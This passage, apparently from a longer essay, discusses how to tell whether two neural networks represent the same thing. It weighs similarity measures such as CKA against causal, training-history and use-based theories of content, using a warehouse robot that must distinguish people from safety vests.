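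Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Laakso and Cottrell had solved a different problem. A neural space has one dimension for each neuron, while a semantic space has one for each property that matters to a concept. A method that can compare networks with different numbers of neurons does not necessarily show whether two people with different beliefs share a concept. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also believes that rocks are livelier than turtles. Fodor and Lepore argue that the geometry does not determine how much people can differ in this way and still have similar concepts of a rock.

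Shea thinks this reply doesn't apply to Churchland's new theory, because it still assumes that each neuron is a semantic dimension, which the theory no longer required. The odd belief about rocks would also affect a comparison of all the distances, provided the inputs included things that differ in liveliness. But that comparison would describe two whole layers, and Fodor and Lepore were asking about a single concept. There is also no obvious threshold between "the same concept, with some differences" and "a different concept".

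Their other argument is more damaging for anyone who relies on one concept. They point out that similarity is always similarity in some respect, and that the choice of respect can matter a great deal. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one, and much of the purpose of cognition is to respond differently to the two. The robot faces the same problem, because an aisle with someone at the far end looks much like an empty aisle. A network that could no longer tell these aisles apart could still have a CKA of 0.998 with the old network.

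### The same pattern, a different subject

Laakso and Cottrell's own networks show that a similarity structure can leave open what a network represents. The networks with the sequential encoding received no information about light. They could learn the task only because the dataset was sorted by colour, with 115 reds first, then 120 yellows, and so on. In the first experiment, their hidden layers resembled those of the networks that received information about light. But if a red sample had been added at the end of the list, as number 628, the networks trained on light would probably have called it red, and those trained on sequence numbers would probably have called it purple, like its neighbours. It is therefore doubtful that both kinds of network represented colour, even though the distances between their hidden-layer activations were similar.

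One defence of the structural view is that researchers compare how both networks arrange the same photographs. Every point in one network therefore has a known partner in the other, and each pair of points corresponds to a photograph of something in the world. This does rule out many coincidences. In the worked example, four photographs form a square in the old layer. Many other networks could arrange four inputs in a square, but far fewer would put these particular photographs at the matching corners.

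But a photograph has many properties. Shared inputs show which photographs a signal groups together, but not which of their common properties it tracks. If the photographs all show people in high-visibility vests, the signal could be tracking the people or the vests. Dujmović and colleagues, whose work on confounded image sets came up earlier, argue that findings about how closely networks resemble primate vision could conflict because researchers mistakenly infer similar mechanisms from similar structure.

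Churchland later pursued a broader programme he called domain-portrayal semantics, which *Prospects for Naturalizing Color* (Isaac, 2008) examines and defends. On this view, the relations among a network's points should mirror the relations among the things they represent, much as a map mirrors a town. This helps identify what the points represent when the candidates have different structures, since a detailed map of one town rarely fits another, but it doesn't help with people and vests that always appear together, because the same map fits both.

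The engineers can add photographs in which people and vests come apart, but the score depends heavily on the mix. Take one network whose layer contains only a person signal and another whose layer contains only a vest signal, with both signals either 1 or −1. CKA is then the square of the correlation between the two signals:

| Photographs | Correlation | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Half people in vests, half empty aisles | 1 | 1 |
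| The same, but 1 percent show a person without a vest or a vest without a person, in equal numbers | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Half people without vests, half vests without people | −1 | 1 |
| Equal numbers of all four combinations | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the signals disagree on every photograph, yet CKA is 1. This is because both networks place the person in the dark coat far from the vest on a hook, and CKA does not depend on which of the two has the positive signal. Only the balanced set in the last row shows that the signals are unrelated.

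Even a balanced set only separates people from vests. People in a warehouse also cast shadows and wear safety boots, and the engineers can separate a person only from the accompanying features they think of. For inputs that nobody has compared, they can rely only on the expectation that networks with similar training will generalize similarly. The hundred copies of BERT that diverged on HANS show how unreliable that expectation can be.

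### Causes, training history and use

According to causal theories, a signal is about whatever reliably causes it. Fodor and Lepore argued against Churchland that if activity along a "redness" dimension is about red because red things cause it, then the representation of dogs could equally be about dogs because dogs cause it. Its position relative to other points would then be irrelevant to its content. The challenge also applies to the 1998 version of Churchland's theory, which relies on both causes and relations.

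The vests are also a problem for causal theories. In the robot's warehouse, people reliably cause the signal, but so do vests, and people may cause it only by wearing them. Shea notes that such theories are known to have trouble assigning one definite content to a representation. Photographs of people without vests would help, but someone would still have to decide which conditions count, and whether they include ones the network has never encountered.

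Shea's own theory adds the network's training history. Shea set it out in the 2003 thesis and defended a proposal about what carries content in such networks in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007). In the thesis, clusters of points in a hidden layer carry the content, and single neurons do not. To find out what a cluster represents:

1. Take the training samples that the trained network classifies correctly, and see which of them fall into the cluster.
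2. Look for a property that these samples share and that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters.
3. Consider only properties that are relevant to what the network's outputs represent, which for an ordinary classifier is whatever its makers trained it to recognize.

NETtalk, a network that learned to turn letters into speech sounds, formed separate clusters for vowels and consonants, although its outputs represented only individual sounds.

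Shea ascribes content to a network only if that content helps explain why the network succeeds on new inputs. In an often-told story, which the researchers never published, a network learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks but failed on a new batch. In the first batch, the tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned the difference in light. Its success on the first batch therefore gave no reason to say that its hidden layer represented tanks.

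On this theory, a network can misrepresent an input, as it does when a new input that shows no person falls into the "person" cluster. For Shea, a very high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure shows that two networks have clusters with the same content, provided that the points form clusters and that both networks learned to give the same outputs for the same samples. A low score does not show that the contents differ, because clusters with the same contents could be arranged differently. The robot's new network learned from additional photographs, so the old and new networks would not strictly meet Shea's conditions even if their score were high.

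Training history can also make two networks differ in meaning even when no test could tell them apart. For example, two teams could train the same network from the same random start on the same photographs, one to detect people and the other to detect vests. If everyone in the photographs wears a vest, the labels coincide and the two networks end up with identical weights. On Shea's theory, their outputs would still have different contents because the teams had different aims, and their hidden clusters might too. Both networks might miss a person without a vest, but only the person detector would be making a mistake. Engineers need this kind of standard to say that a network has gone wrong, but it can't help them predict what the network will do.

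Other accounts emphasize use. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) write that calling brain activity a representation implies that later neurons use the information in a way that contributes to behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the activity and observing the effects, as in the signal exchanges between networks described earlier. Fodor and Lepore point out that the use of a pattern can change while the pattern stays the same. A state of a few neurons might make an animal flee, but the same state might not have that effect if those neurons were part of a larger brain. Something similar happened to the robot when retraining swapped its two neurons.

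A theory of meaning can also combine structure and history. *Neurosemantics* (2002), a dissertation that predates Churchland's work of the same title, argues that the cortex builds models whose structure matches structures in the environment, and that what a model represents depends on how the model-building process is meant to work and on its past interactions with the environment.

### Evidence that "person" kept its meaning

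The accounts call for different evidence about the robot, and each can give a verdict that the others would reject.

| What fixes the content | Evidence that "person" kept its meaning | A verdict that others would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Relations among points | Photographs of people keep their distances from one another and from all other photographs | Doubling the lighting activations alters "person", even though the person signal is unchanged |
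| Causes | People raise the signal with or without vests, and vests alone do not | A signal that nothing in the robot uses can still mean "person" |
| Training history | The network learned to recognize people, and it succeeds on new photographs because they show people | Two networks with identical weights can differ in meaning |
| Use | Raising the signal in a picture of an empty aisle makes the robot back off | A signal that the robot treats as "person" keeps that meaning even if coat stands now cause it |

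On a strict structural theory, the doubling in the first row changes what "person" means somewhat. That is hard to accept for engineering purposes, because the old "person" readout would work exactly as before. A defender could reply that only the order of the distances matters, or only the nearest neighbours, but then whether the meaning has changed depends on the choice of similarity measure.

The accounts based on causes and use fit the robot's task better, because the instruction to keep away from people is about people and how the robot acts around them. Applying these accounts requires photographs in which people and vests appear separately, and experiments that change the signal. A similarity score cannot replace either. Training records also matter, since they show what the engineers meant the network to recognize and whether the photographs ever required it to distinguish people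 from their vests.
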